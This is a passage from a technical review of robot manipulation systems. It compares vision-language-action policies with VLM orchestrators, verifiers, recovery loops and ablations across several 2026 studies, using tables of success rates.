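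Retries also help much less than the independent model predicts. On recorded frames, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which does the checking here, accepts 59.4% of finished subgoals and rejects 96.6% of unfinished ones, almost exactly the rates in the earlier worked example. The measured success rate is 8.3%, whereas that example predicted 94% over five steps with unlimited retries and at least 45% with a limit of three attempts per step.

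Verifier mistakes explain only a little of this gap, because even a perfect check reaches just 11.1%. Repeated failures are a bigger problem. The version with the VLM check completed 42% of all subgoals in the first half of its time budget, but only 13% of the remaining ones in the second half. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the second figure would have been much higher. The developers report that the VLA often spent most of its time moving aimlessly or trying to reach the object. Repeating the command from the same position changes little, so the next attempt often fails for the same reason.

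The bare policy keeps moving until it succeeds or runs out of time, so its one-subgoal rate of 85.4% already includes second and third grasps. Adding an orchestrator that triggers retries therefore helps less than the formula assumes. In longer tasks, the subgoals also share one time budget, so a difficult object can use up the time meant for the others. In one group of WidowX tasks, even the perfect-check version never issued the command for 43% of subgoals.

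### How good were the planner and the verifier?

The developers also tested ten VLMs without a robot, using the opening images of all 145 tasks and 562 frames recorded during runs.

| Model | Whole plan correct | Accepts finished subgoals | Rejects unfinished subgoals | Status of every subgoal correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 75.2% | 68.2% | 34.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.0% | 69.0% | 79.9% | 47.9% |
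| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.1% | 59.4% | 96.6% | 70.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 71.1% | 86.4% | 53.2% |

Planning is easier for the models than tracking what the robot has done. An open model with 8 billion parameters plans almost as well as the best proprietary ones, but no model judged every subgoal in a frame correctly more than 70.8% of the time. The smallest model doesn't work as a verifier because it marks 66% of unfinished subgoals as finished, nearly the same as the 68% it marks for subgoals that are finished.

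During actual runs, Gemini accepted 61.8% of finished subgoals, about the same as on the recorded frames. But only 88.6% of its acceptances were correct, compared with 98.8% in the worked example. At 88.6%, five acceptances in a row would all be correct about 55% of the time. The drop could come from checking unfinished subgoals more often rather than from worse judgement. If Gemini still rejected 96.6% of unfinished subgoals, a precision of 88.6% would mean that the subgoal was finished at only about 30% of checks. That is plausible, because the orchestrator also requests a check when a long time passes without the gripper releasing anything.

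More images may help a system switch between steps at the right time. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) describes a related system whose progress evaluator can receive several recent frames. Using six frames instead of one raised the share of correctly timed switches from 77.0% to 96.6%.

### Where the subgoals were lost

The developers used the simulator's logs to assign one cause to each unfinished subgoal. Without a check, the main cause was that the orchestrator moved on too early and never came back, which accounted for 33% to 43% of all subgoals, depending on the trigger. With the VLM check, this fell to 3.4%, and all orchestrator mistakes together came to 7.1%. In most of the remaining failures, either the robot never reached the subgoal because it was still retrying earlier ones, or the VLA failed to handle the object.

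The two arms failed in different ways. The Franka almost never missed a grasp, but without a planner, π0.5 put the object in the wrong container for 15.4% of subgoals. The VLM check reduced this to 4.8%. The WidowX policy often failed to touch the object.

Adding an orchestrator also made the Franka robot more likely to undo a completed subgoal. It picked up an object it had already placed correctly in about 5% of cases with an orchestrator and 0.2% without one. This can happen when a verifier rejects a finished placement or the plan restarts, because the robot then receives the same command again.

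In 32% of the failed episodes with a required order, the robot made every placement but in the wrong order, so the failure doesn't show up as a lost subgoal. The simulator's placement test is also imprecise. On the WidowX, 60% of the objects it counted as misplaced were on the correct destination but didn't meet its exact criteria.

### Motion primitives instead of a VLA

PSP-Agent replaces the VLA with tools such as "pick" and "place", which a VLM calls as it plans the task. The tools find the object in a depth image, compute the movement and report whether it worked. PSP-Agent scored 40.1%, compared with 25.0% for the planner above the VLA. Both use the same Gemini model, so the difference isn't due to the VLM. PSP-Agent also beat the version with a perfect check, which suggests that the VLA's movements limited that version more than its planning or checking did.

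Primitives don't guarantee a good result. CaP-X has them too, but it writes a whole program before checking anything, and it scored only 25.0%. PSP-Agent's own checks wrongly marked 16.2% of all subgoals as finished. GPT-Policy chooses each call from a new image and reached 62.0%, but it also runs on a stronger model.

The developers also tested PSP-Agent on real robot arms, where it had to use depth estimated from ordinary images instead of the simulator's exact values.

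| Real-robot tasks | Episodes per system | Bare policy | Plan, VLM check | PSP-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, 1 subgoal | 24 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 100% |
| WidowX, 2 or 3 subgoals | 84 | 1.2% | 31.0% | 76.2% |
| Franka, 2 to 5 subgoals | 36 | 5.6% | 58.3% | 75.0% |

Planning clearly also helps on real robots. The gap between PSP-Agent and the checked VLA is convincing on the WidowX but not on the Franka. On the Franka's five-object task, PSP-Agent was allowed nearly twice as many steps as the other systems, and its three successes in 12 episodes all came past the other systems' step limit. The developers had also run PSP-Agent on that task once before, with no successes. They left that run out of their results and recorded no reason for repeating it.

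PSP-Agent's model fees averaged $0.13 per simulated episode and $0.33 per success, compared with $4.02 and $6.49 for GPT-Policy. GPT-Policy made between 42 and 71 model calls per episode, depending on the group of tasks, and simulated time did not advance during these calls. On a real robot, an object could move while the model was computing. All the tasks involve picking up and placing objects on a table, so they don't test pushing, opening drawers or folding, where prewritten primitives would probably compare less favorably with a VLA.

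### Why did TiPToP score only 9.4%?

Shen and colleagues ran 165 trials, in which TiPToP succeeded 98 times and π0.5-DROID 55 times. In *LADDER*, TiPToP's success rate was 9.4%, no better than the bare policy's 11.0%. The two results are more consistent than they look, because TiPToP succeeded on 58% of *LADDER*'s one-subgoal tasks, almost the same as its 59% in the earlier trials. Its success rate fell to 21% on tasks with two subgoals and to zero on tasks with five.

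The planner is the main reason TiPToP does worse on longer tasks. It tries to plan the whole task before the robot moves, so it needs grasps, placements and paths that all work together. It found no plan for 5% of subgoals in one-subgoal tasks and for 74% in five-subgoal tasks. If the search fails, the robot places nothing, including objects it could have managed. An orchestrator that planned one object at a time would avoid this. Open-loop execution also causes failures, since a longer plan contains more grasps that can slip.

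Some tasks also don't fit TiPToP's goal format, which describes the final arrangement of objects and has no obvious way to express "first put the carrot on the plate, then on the towel". TiPToP succeeded in 1 of 304 episodes of this kind, and in none of the 168 that required an object to return to an earlier place. Excluding all these episodes would raise its score to only about 12%, so the format explains much less of the low score than the planner's failures do.

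The benchmark also rarely tests TiPToP's main strength, interpreting indirect instructions, because nearly every instruction names the objects. On the Franka, the arm used in both studies, TiPToP scored 17.3% and π0.5 alone scored 19.6%. The gap was about as small in the outside team's trials with plainly worded instructions.

### Familiar scenes with altered tasks

A short task can still lie outside a policy's training data. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark on which fine-tuned policies often succeed more than 95% of the time, and LIBERO-PRO alters its tasks. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that PatchWAM, a single policy, succeeded in 98.4% of unaltered trials and 96.8% of trials with reworded instructions. Success fell to 8.8% when the objects started in different positions, and to 5.0% when the instruction asked for a different task in the same scene. PatchWAM had apparently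 learned which movement goes with which scene and made little use of the instruction.

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) tests whether an orchestrator can correct this without further training. In the paper's system, called Pigey, a general VLM receives camera images and a numbered list of detected objects, then calls one tool at a time. One tool sends a short command to π0.5. Others grasp or place an object with conventional controllers, return the arm to its home position, or ask a VLM whether a cropped image shows the intended object.

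Galanti and colleagues used six sets of altered tasks, three with swapped positions and three with changed instructions. The version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO averaged 12.8% success alone. Pigey, which adds a VLM as orchestrator, averaged 53.3% with Claude Opus 4.7. They tried nine configurations of seven VLMs, and the weakest, GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, averaged 44.3%. At high effort, GPT-5.5 averaged 49.0%. Adding the orchestrator therefore made a much bigger difference than the choice of VLM.

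The improvement isn't all due to planning, because Pigey can also grasp and place objects without π0.5. Galanti and colleagues don't report results for a version that had to use π0.5 for every movement, so the contribution of the extra controllers is unknown.

The choice of policy matters even more. *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from a different fine-tuned π0.5, whose name suggests that it was trained on all 130 LIBERO tasks. Without a planner, that policy averaged 56.2% on the same six sets, slightly more than Pigey. A better-trained single model could therefore have achieved most of Pigey's gain over the weaker policy.

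A planner can still improve the stronger policy. In Harness VLA, a coding agent uses conventional controllers to move the arm near the object and calls the VLA only for contact, such as grasping. If the grasp fails, the agent moves the arm before calling the VLA again, and the new starting position may be closer to those in its training data. Unlike Pigey, the agent also practises each task beforehand in one arrangement, with resets allowed, and stores the sequence of calls that worked.

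The table adds *RHO* (2026), a coding agent with no training on LIBERO. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Altered tasks | Weaker π0.5 | Pigey | RHO | Stronger π0.5 | Harness VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object set, positions swapped | 17 | 54 | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Object set, new instruction | 1 | 54 | 37 | 71 | 88 |
| Spatial set, positions swapped | 20 | 66 | 53 | 59 | 80 |
| Spatial set, new instruction | 1 | 80 | 62 | 42 | 94 |
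| Goal set, positions swapped | 38 | 44 | 51 | 42 | 87 |
| Goal set, new instruction | 0 | 22 | 56 | 45 | 87 |
| Average | 12.8 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 56.2 | 87.7 |

The gain over the stronger policy depends partly on the practice. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the goal set without the stored experience, success with new instructions fell only from 87% to 79%, still far above the policy's own 45%. With swapped positions, it fell from 87% to 31%, below the policy's own 42%, although with 100 trials each, the difference between 31% and 42% could be chance. A general model can apparently interpret a new instruction without practice, but it needs practice to learn how to combine the controllers with the VLA when the objects have moved.

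On LIBERO's unaltered tasks, the orchestrator made almost no difference, with 96.0% success compared with 95.3% for the policy alone. Zhang and colleagues also tested longer household tasks in simulated kitchens, using a different VLA. Their best version raised overall success from 30% to 57%, but only from 5% to 14% on multi-step tasks absent from training.

A single model can follow new instructions without an orchestrator. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained one 27-billion-parameter reasoning model by trial and error on LIBERO. It reasons in text and then outputs the gripper's next position, with no planner, tools or separate VLA. When the instruction asked for a new task in a familiar scene, it succeeded in 57.4% of episodes, compared with 0.75% for a π0.5 trained on demonstrations. The weakness that Pigey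 corrects therefore seems to come from how developers train VLAs rather than from using a single model.

### Pigey on a real arm

On a real Franka arm, Pigey uses tools from TiPToP for picking and placing, but adds a check between them. The robot may place an object only after the gripper's width sensor shows that it is holding something, and the VLM also inspects the wrist camera's image for the right object. If two attempts to pick something up fail, Pigey switches to π0.5. It uses π0.5 from the start for cables and cloth, because TiPToP's grasp planning is unreliable for them.

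Galanti and colleagues compared Pigey with each of its two components on 30 tasks, with five trials per task.

| Type of task | Tasks | π0.5-DROID | TiPToP | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick and place | 4 | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| World knowledge | 4 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Choosing by a condition | 4 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Several steps | 4 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Spatial reasoning | 4 | 20% | 75% | 100% |
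| Obstacles and safety | 4 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Recovery from a disturbance | 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Memory | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 30 | 16.7% | 48.7% | 97.3% |

TiPToP does nearly as well as Pigey when the robot only has to work out which object a person means, for example "something you would put in ratatouille". One VLM query before moving is enough for that. The robot has to look again when the scene changes or something is hidden. In one task, it has to put a doll in a basket, but the doll is under a box. Pigey lifts the box, looks again and finds the doll. TiPToP can't do this because it plans from its first view.

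These tasks suit Pigey unusually well. Its prompt contains general strategies that closely match some of them, such as finding the smallest container that fits an object, restoring a scene after someone rearranges it, and repeating a sequence of moves a person has demonstrated. It also has special tools for turning the camera away and back, which the rearrangement task needs. Pigey's 97.3% therefore doesn't predict how it would do on tasks its designers hadn't anticipated.

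The movements were also easy for this arm. Of π0.5's 125 failures, 86 began with the wrong object and only one with a failed grasp. An orchestrator can help a lot when a policy grasps well but chooses the wrong object. The WidowX policy in *LADDER* often couldn't reach the object, and most long tasks remained unfinished even with a perfect plan and perfect checks.

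## How much of the gain comes from checking and recovery?

An orchestrator such as Pigey both divides the task and checks and corrects each step, so comparing it with a bare VLA measures the combined effect. Separating the two effects requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Monitor, halt and redirect

A robot may make a mistake worse while a VLM is still checking whether one has occurred. *VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator designed around this problem. The full system has a VLA, plus tools for grasping and placing that the version in *LADDER* lacked.

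Suppose the robot has to put a lemon in a bowl. The VLM, Claude Opus 4.6, lists the subgoals and sends the first one to the VLA, π0.5, which controls the arm at 15 actions a second. About every five seconds, the VLM receives a new image with the current subgoal and its recent decisions. It can let the VLA continue, advance to the next subgoal or start a recovery.

If the gripper is holding an orange, the VLM should start recovery. The arm stops, and the VLM receives a fuller record of the task. It can resume the movement if the alarm was false, replan the remaining subgoals, reword the command, or call a grasp or place tool. The grasp tool finds the lemon in the image, computes a grasp from depth measurements and moves the gripper there. Even if the grasp fails, the gripper ends up close to the lemon, where the VLA has a clear view and can pick it up.

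Each VLM query takes one to five seconds, so a mistake can continue for up to ten seconds before the arm stops. That is fast enough to correct a gripper that is holding the wrong fruit, but too slow to catch a falling fruit. Stopping is also safe only for some robots, since a humanoid that froze mid-step could fall over.

### What the whole loop adds

Chen and colleagues also built RoboVoLo, a set of 126 simulated tasks that require common sense, memory, general knowledge or careful reading. Examples include "Reverse the two-block stack" and "Put all the fruits into the bowl except the orange". They ran each task three times in simulation, then ran 14 of them three times each on a real Franka arm.

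| System | Plans and checks | What moves the arm | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | No | VLA | 12.57% | 6 of 42 |
| VoLo without the VLA | Yes | Grasp and place tools | 17.76% | 19 of 42 |
| VoLo with only the VLA | Yes | VLA | 34.97% | 17 of 42 |
| Full VoLo | Yes | Both | 41.80% | 18 of 42 |

In simulation, adding the VLM to the same VLA nearly tripled its success rate. Adding the tools raised it by another 7 percentage points, a difference close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. About three quarters of the total gain therefore came from the VLM, which added no new way of moving the arm.

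On the real arm, every version of VoLo clearly beat π0.5 alone, but 42 trials each are too few to rank the versions. The version without the VLA did much better than it had in simulation, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the grasp tool works better with real contact than with simulated contact.

All three versions plan and check, so these results don't show how much each contributes. In *LADDER*, a plan with only a timer accounted for about half of the checked planner's gain over the bare policy, and the VLM's check accounted for about a quarter.

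Chen and colleagues used VoLo's simulation logs to count failures and recoveries in 90 episodes of the common-sense tasks. They recorded a failure whenever the robot grasped the wrong object, put something in the wrong place or made no progress for ten seconds. π0.5 alone had failures in 86 episodes and recovered in 11 of them, while full VoLo had failures in 70 and recovered in 38. Full VoLo completed 49 of the 90 tasks, and only 20 of its episodes were free of failures, so at least 29 of its successes came after a failure. The VLM may not have caused all of those recoveries, because a VLA sometimes drops a wrong object or retries a grasp by itself.

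A loop also needs a policy that can respond to it, since rewording a command can't help much if the policy barely uses it. With another VLA, MolmoAct2, the full loop reached only 12.57%, the same as π0.5 without a loop. Chen and colleagues also tested a π0.5 trained for LIBERO on new multi-step tasks. It met 35% of the goal conditions with explicit instructions and 30% with no instruction.

### Taking recovery away

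*LiLo-VLA* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the clearest tests of recovery. The system follows a given list of skills, such as picking up a pot and then placing it on a stove. For each skill, a motion planner moves the gripper to a standard position above the object, and a VLA handles the contact. The system then checks the object's position. If a pick fails, it remeasures the object's position, returns the gripper to the standard position and retries. If a placement fails, it treats the object as dropped and goes back to the pick.

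The table shows success rates in per cent. Yang and colleagues trained π0.5 on full demonstrations of the familiar sequences. In the longest tasks, π0.5 received one command at a time.

| System | Familiar order | New order | 9 to 16 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| LiLo-VLA without recovery | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Full LiLo-VLA | 78 | 85 | 44 |

Without recovery, the modular system did far worse than the single model, π0.5, on familiar sequences. It could carry out some new sequences that π0.5 couldn't, but recovery added another 62 points on new sequences.

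LiLo-VLA's retries seem to have been close to independent, unlike those in *LADDER*. Without recovery, LiLo-VLA averaged 13% on the shorter tasks. If each task had four skills, a success rate of about 60% per skill would explain this, because 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. With three independent attempts, each skill would succeed 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time. This predicts success rates of about 77% on the shorter tasks and 47% on the longest ones, close to the measured 82% and 44%. The number of attempts is a guess, but the match suggests that returning to a standard position made each attempt nearly independent of the last.

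When Yang and colleagues removed the motion planner but kept recovery, success fell from 69% to zero across all tasks. Removing recovery instead lowered it to 8%. The two losses add up to more than the system's whole success rate because each part depends on the other, so no single percentage can describe how much of such a system's gain comes from recovery.

The checks were also unrealistically accurate, because the simulator supplied exact object positions. On a real arm, LiLo-VLA averaged 85% over eight tasks, but a person judged whether each skill had succeeded. These results show how well recovery works when failure detection is reliable.

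Other ablations show that detection and correction depend on each other. In *VLCP* (2026), a VLM writes a short control program and revises it every 50 steps. When the VLM wrote the program only once, success fell to nearly zero in every group of scenes, even though the program still reacted to the scene at every step. *VLCP* also relied on exact object positions from the simulator. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) adds a small verifier that can interrupt a VLA's action chunk, but detecting a problem wasn't enough unless the VLA also planned a new movement.

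### Memory, verification and rollback

*HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds three functions to OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, without changing its weights. The researchers removed each function separately.

- The memory stores images from earlier in the task, with notes on which subgoals the robot has completed. At each step, it retrieves the three entries most similar to the current view and adds them to the instruction as text.
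- The verifier is a small network that estimates, before each action, whether the action will lead to a failure within five steps. Above a probability of 65%, HELM starts a recovery.
- Rollback prompts OpenVLA to return to an earlier good state and then repeats the subgoal, up to three times.

Zeng and colleagues tested the system on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with five or six subgoals each. In a separate test, they disturbed the robot partway through by moving an object up to 5 cm in each direction or by opening or closing the gripper.

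| System | Normal success | Success after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58.4% | 12.3% |
| OpenVLA with four times the context | 63.8% | 14.7% |
| OpenVLA fine-tuned on the verifier's data | 69.3% | 18.2% |
| HELM without memory or verifier | 62.4% | 15.2% |
| HELM without memory | 70.3% | 38.4% |
| HELM without verifier | 73.1% | 41.7% |
| HELM without rollback | 75.2% | 23.1% |
| Full HELM | 81.5% | 54.2% |

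Without its memory and verifier, HELM still divides the task into subgoals and detects when each is complete, but it beats OpenVLA by only 4 points. Dividing the task therefore explains little of HELM's 23-point gain. Memory matters most in normal runs, and rollback matters most after a disturbance. Giving OpenVLA four times as many past images adds only 5.4 points, so a record of completed subgoals seems more useful than more past images.

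Zeng and colleagues' ablation gives only weak support for their claim that the verifier depends critically on memory. Removing the stored image from the verifier's input lowered performance by 2.3 points, while removing the verifier altogether lowered it by 8.4, so the verifier kept most of its benefit without the image.

HELM has run only in simulation, and rollback assumes that the robot can undo its actions. A version that replanned from the failed state instead reached 76.3%, about the same as having no rollback. The paper's results for individual tasks average 56.8% for OpenVLA and 79.6% for HELM, which differ slightly from the headline figures, although the gain is nearly the same.

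### A fast critic on a real robot

A small model can check much more often than a large VLM. *Critic in the Loop* (Yi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines a planner and a VLA, both based on π0.5, with a critic of about 0.2 billion parameters that checks the camera images 20 times a second. The critic outputs either a progress score or a token that means something has gone wrong. The planner chooses a new subtask when the critic outputs that token, when the current subtask is nearly complete, or after 180 checks (about nine seconds) without new progress. In the last case, the robot also moves its arms back to their starting position.

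Yi and colleagues compared three systems on a real two-armed robot, with ten trials of each system in each setting. In the tableware scenes, the robot had to stack plates, bowls and cups. In the desk task, it had to open a plastic bag and put two bottles and a tissue inside.

| Scene | VLA alone | Planner and VLA | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware in order | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Tableware mixed up | 0 | 6 | 9 |
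| Cup on the unfamiliar side | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Cup knocked over by a person | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Whole desk task | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The planner helped when the tableware was mixed up and the robot had to choose objects by size. Elsewhere, the results without a critic were inconsistent. Without a critic, the planner chose a subtask before every action chunk and often switched back and forth between subtasks. The critic therefore helped partly by not calling the planner while the VLA was making progress.

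A simple recovery rule helped when the cup was on the unfamiliar side. The right arm kept reaching for the cup but couldn't grasp it. When the critic detected that the robot wasn't making progress, the arms moved back, which let the robot try its left arm. This worked only because the VLA had learned to handle bowls with that arm. Without the bowl data, the full system failed all ten trials.

The system with the critic also has a short memory of the last event and a rule for resetting the arms, and the planner-and-VLA system has neither. Yi and colleagues didn't test these parts separately, so the table doesn't show how much the critic's judgements contributed by themselves.

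### When the verifier is wrong

Accepting an unfinished step usually does more harm than rejecting a finished one, so it matters which mistake a VLM tends to make.

Chen and colleagues compared the VLM's judgements with the simulator's records over the same 90 common-sense episodes. The table shows four kinds of error and each VLM's success rate on all of RoboVoLo.

| VLM | RoboVoLo success | Wrong plans | Unfinished step accepted | Finished step rejected | Failures missed |
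|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 4 | 22 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5% | 9 | 66 | 23 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.0% | 2 | 61 | 21 | 81 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.0% | 8 | 136 | 41 | 89 |

The VLMs differed much more in checking than in planning. Opus, which had the highest success rate, rejected finished steps more often than it accepted unfinished ones. The other three accepted unfinished steps about three times as often as they rejected finished ones. These are counts, not error rates, so they also depend on how many unfinished steps each VLM had to judge.

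Wrong judgements of completion make up over two thirds of every VLM's errors in the published count. That count seems to include many wrong acceptances twice, once for the VLM's answer and once for the decision to move on, because the two figures nearly match for each VLM. If each is counted once, the share is between 57% and 78%, still the largest of any kind of error for all four VLMs.

How sure a verifier should be before it accepts a step depends on the cost of each mistake. If accepting an unfinished step costs A and rejecting a finished one costs R, the verifier should accept when the probability that the step is done exceeds

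A / (A + R)

Suppose that moving on from an unfinished step ruins 200 seconds of work (A), while a needless retry takes 20 seconds (R). The verifier should be at least 200/220 ≈ 91% sure that a step is finished before accepting it. If the retry also has a one-in-four chance of ruining the same 200 seconds of work, R rises to 20 + 200/4 = 70 seconds and the threshold falls to 74%. A final check that catches skipped steps lowers A, so the verifier can accept steps with less certainty.

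VoLo's prompts contain opposite rules for doubtful cases. During monitoring, the VLM should treat a doubtful subgoal as still in progress. When replanning, it should assume that a doubtful object is already in place, which is meant to stop it from inventing unnecessary subgoals. Replanning can therefore drop a step that the VLM correctly kept open during monitoring.

Verifier errors can also distort an ablation. To measure the value of recovery, *NovaPlan* (2026) ends a trial as soon as the verifier reports a failure. If the verifier wrongly rejects a finished step, the trial counts as a failure even though the robot made no mistake, which inflates the measured benefit of recovery.

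### Can one network learn to check and retry?

Training a policy on its own failures may make a separate verifier unnecessary in normal runs, but it may not make the policy much better at recovering from disturbances. Fine-tuning OpenVLA on the data used to train HELM's verifier raised normal success by 11 points, more than the 8 points lost when Zeng and colleagues removed the verifier from HELM. Success after a disturbance rose only from 12% to 18%.

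Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, went further by training a VLA on repeated rounds of its own attempts. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took control to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learned to predict how many steps remained before success. The training method, Recap, then scores each action by its advantage:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value afterwards − value before

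Each step has a reward of −1, and the value is minus the predicted number of remaining steps. If the prediction falls from 100 steps to 60 over 20 steps, the advantage is −20 − 60 + 100 = 20. If the robot makes no progress and the prediction stays at 100, the advantage is −20. During training, the VLA receives a text label for each action, which is "positive" if the action's advantage was high. When the robot is deployed, the label is always "positive", so the VLA outputs the kind of action that led to progress.

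The value function resembles Yi and colleagues' critic, which also predicts the time left before completion. But π∗0.6 needs the value function only during training, so no separate model has to check or interrupt the robot after training.

Training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except the varied laundry, and it made espresso for 13 hours straight. In another test, a policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

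Some of this behaviour involves correcting mistakes. Physical Intelligence's web article *π∗0.6* (2025) reports that the robot sometimes picks up several flattened boxes stuck together and has to put the extra ones back. It also refolds a box after a mistake. But Amin and colleagues don't report how often the robot recovered from a failure, so the improvement may come mainly from making fewer mistakes.

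π∗0.6 also isn't a pure test of a single model without division. Like π0.5, it predicts a subtask in words before it acts, and the espresso task uses a high-level language policy. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) combines the two approaches differently. It monitors the robot from outside, but the same frozen π0.5 carries out the recovery after receiving a prompt that describes the robot's state.

Learning from experience takes a lot of human work. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections, and people also had to label the results and reset the scene. VoLo needed no further training for the RoboVoLo tasks. Amin and colleagues didn't compare π∗0.6 with an orchestrator or test it with a verifier, so it is unclear how much external checking could add to a policy that has already practised the task.

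## Should planning and control be separate models or parts of one network?

A robot may need a new subgoal only every few seconds, but its motors need new commands many times a second. Large VLMs choose subgoals well but produce movement slowly. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) reports that π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs movement as tokens, needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. Developers therefore usually add a smaller, faster network to generate the actions. They can train it together with the VLM as one model, as in π0.5, or keep the planner and the policy as separate models that exchange messages, as in Hi Robot.

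### What the planner passes to the policy

The table compares π0.5 and GR00T N1 with three newer systems, from *H-VLA* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), *HiVLA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows whether errors in the robot's movements change the planner during training.

| System | What the planner passes on | How often | Movement errors change the planner |
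|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | A phrase and internal features | Phrase less often than actions | Yes |
| GR00T N1 | Internal features | 10 times a second | Yes |
| H-VLA | The gripper's next key position and internal features | With every chunk of up to 16 actions | Partly |
| HiVLA | A command and a box around the object | About every 1.9 seconds | No |
| τ0-VLA | A command | About once a second | No |

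In π0.5, a smaller set of weights inside the same model, called the action expert, generates the actions and can use the VLM's internal features as well as the phrase. GR00T N1 passes only the features.

A shared network can also pool data from different sources. Black and colleagues had only about 400 hours of demonstrations by mobile robots in real homes, and 97.6% of the examples in π0.5's first stage of training came from other sources. Recordings of other robots helped teach movements, while web data and people's spoken step-by-step instructions helped teach which subgoal comes next. A separate planner could learn from the web data and spoken instructions too, but that training wouldn't improve the features the actions depend on.

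H-VLA passes on a "key action", which is seven numbers per arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its angle and one for whether it is open or closed. To move a carrot to a plate, the first key action would be a closed gripper at the carrot and the next an open gripper above the plate. The software picks out the frame right after the gripper opens or closes in each demonstration, so nobody has to label key actions by hand. But it can miss important moments when the gripper doesn't open or close, such as the start of a push.

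H-VLA (the H stands for hierarchical) predicts a new key action with every chunk of movement, so despite its name it doesn't split the task by time scale. Peng and colleagues train all its parts together, but during training the module that generates movements receives the correct key action from the demonstration. It receives the predicted one only when the robot is running. Movement errors therefore change the VLM that both modules share, but they don't directly correct the module that predicts key actions.

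HiVLA's planner outputs a short command, an object's name, and a box around that object. The software crops the full-resolution camera image to the box, and the policy receives the crop along with the command and an image of the whole scene. The planner takes 1.9 seconds per plan and the policy takes 0.16 seconds per 16 actions, so the two run in parallel.

Yang and colleagues tested this interface by corrupting the planner's messages. When every box was wrong, success fell from 83% to 57%, because the policy could often still find the object in the wider image. When every command was wrong, success fell to 12%, because the policy carries out the command it is given.

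τ0-VLA passes on only text. Its planner works in the background and keeps replacing the current command, which the policy reads without waiting, about 30 times a second. If the planner is slow, the arm carries on with the previous command. Other systems pass on spatial information without a command for each subgoal. HAMSTER, for example, draws a path in the camera image for the policy to follow.

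### Can a VLA plan for itself?

Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tests whether a VLA that reasons in words still benefits from a separate planner. The VLA can write down its next step and describe the motion before it moves. In one run, a humanoid robot dropped a water bottle from its right hand, and it landed near the left. The VLA then wrote that its next step was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. A single network can therefore sometimes detect a failure and recover without a separate verifier. Writing down steps also improved the VLA's progress on tasks such as sorting clothes by colour.

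The team then compared three systems on eight long tasks, using two kinds of two-armed robot and alternating between the systems on the same robot:

- the VLA alone, writing down its steps
- the same VLA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general VLM, as the orchestrator
- the same VLA with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM with extra training in spatial reasoning, planning and judging progress, as the orchestrator.

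For example, the orchestrator might check the weather forecast for London and send the VLA an instruction to pack a rain jacket. The VLA would then divide this into picking up the jacket and putting it in the suitcase.

The VLA alone scored at most 44% for progress on any task. With the specialised orchestrator, progress was often near 80%, and on the more complex tasks it was nearly double that with the general orchestrator. The team also recorded why subgoals failed.

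| Cause of failure | General orchestrator | Specialised orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong command | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| All failures | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. The VLA also failed less often, even though it was the same model with both orchestrators. Assuming each failed subgoal had one cause, the VLA failed at 17% of correctly planned subgoals under the general orchestrator and 10% under the specialised one. The specialised orchestrator's wording may have suited the VLA better.

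A failure rate of 22% is still high for long tasks. One of the eight tasks, putting blocks in a drawer, has nine steps. If failures were independent and the robot never retried, it would complete all nine only about 11% of the time.

The comparison between orchestrators changes only one model, so it shows that the choice of planner matters a great deal and that a strong general VLM isn't automatically a good planner. The comparison with the VLA alone is much harder to interpret. Three of the eight tasks need a web search, for instance to find out which foods contain nuts, and the orchestrator does the searching. Two more require the robot to remember an earlier arrangement and restore it. The VLA is also a smaller model that the team optimised mainly for producing actions. A larger single network with a search tool and a memory might close much of the gap.

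### Does robot training damage the VLM?

The usual argument for a separate planner is that a VLM loses some of its general reasoning when developers train it on robot movements. Robot data sets are small and narrow compared with the internet data it learned from. Yang and colleagues give this loss as their main reason for HiVLA's design. A planner that never learns movements should keep its reasoning, and developers can replace it when a better VLM becomes available.

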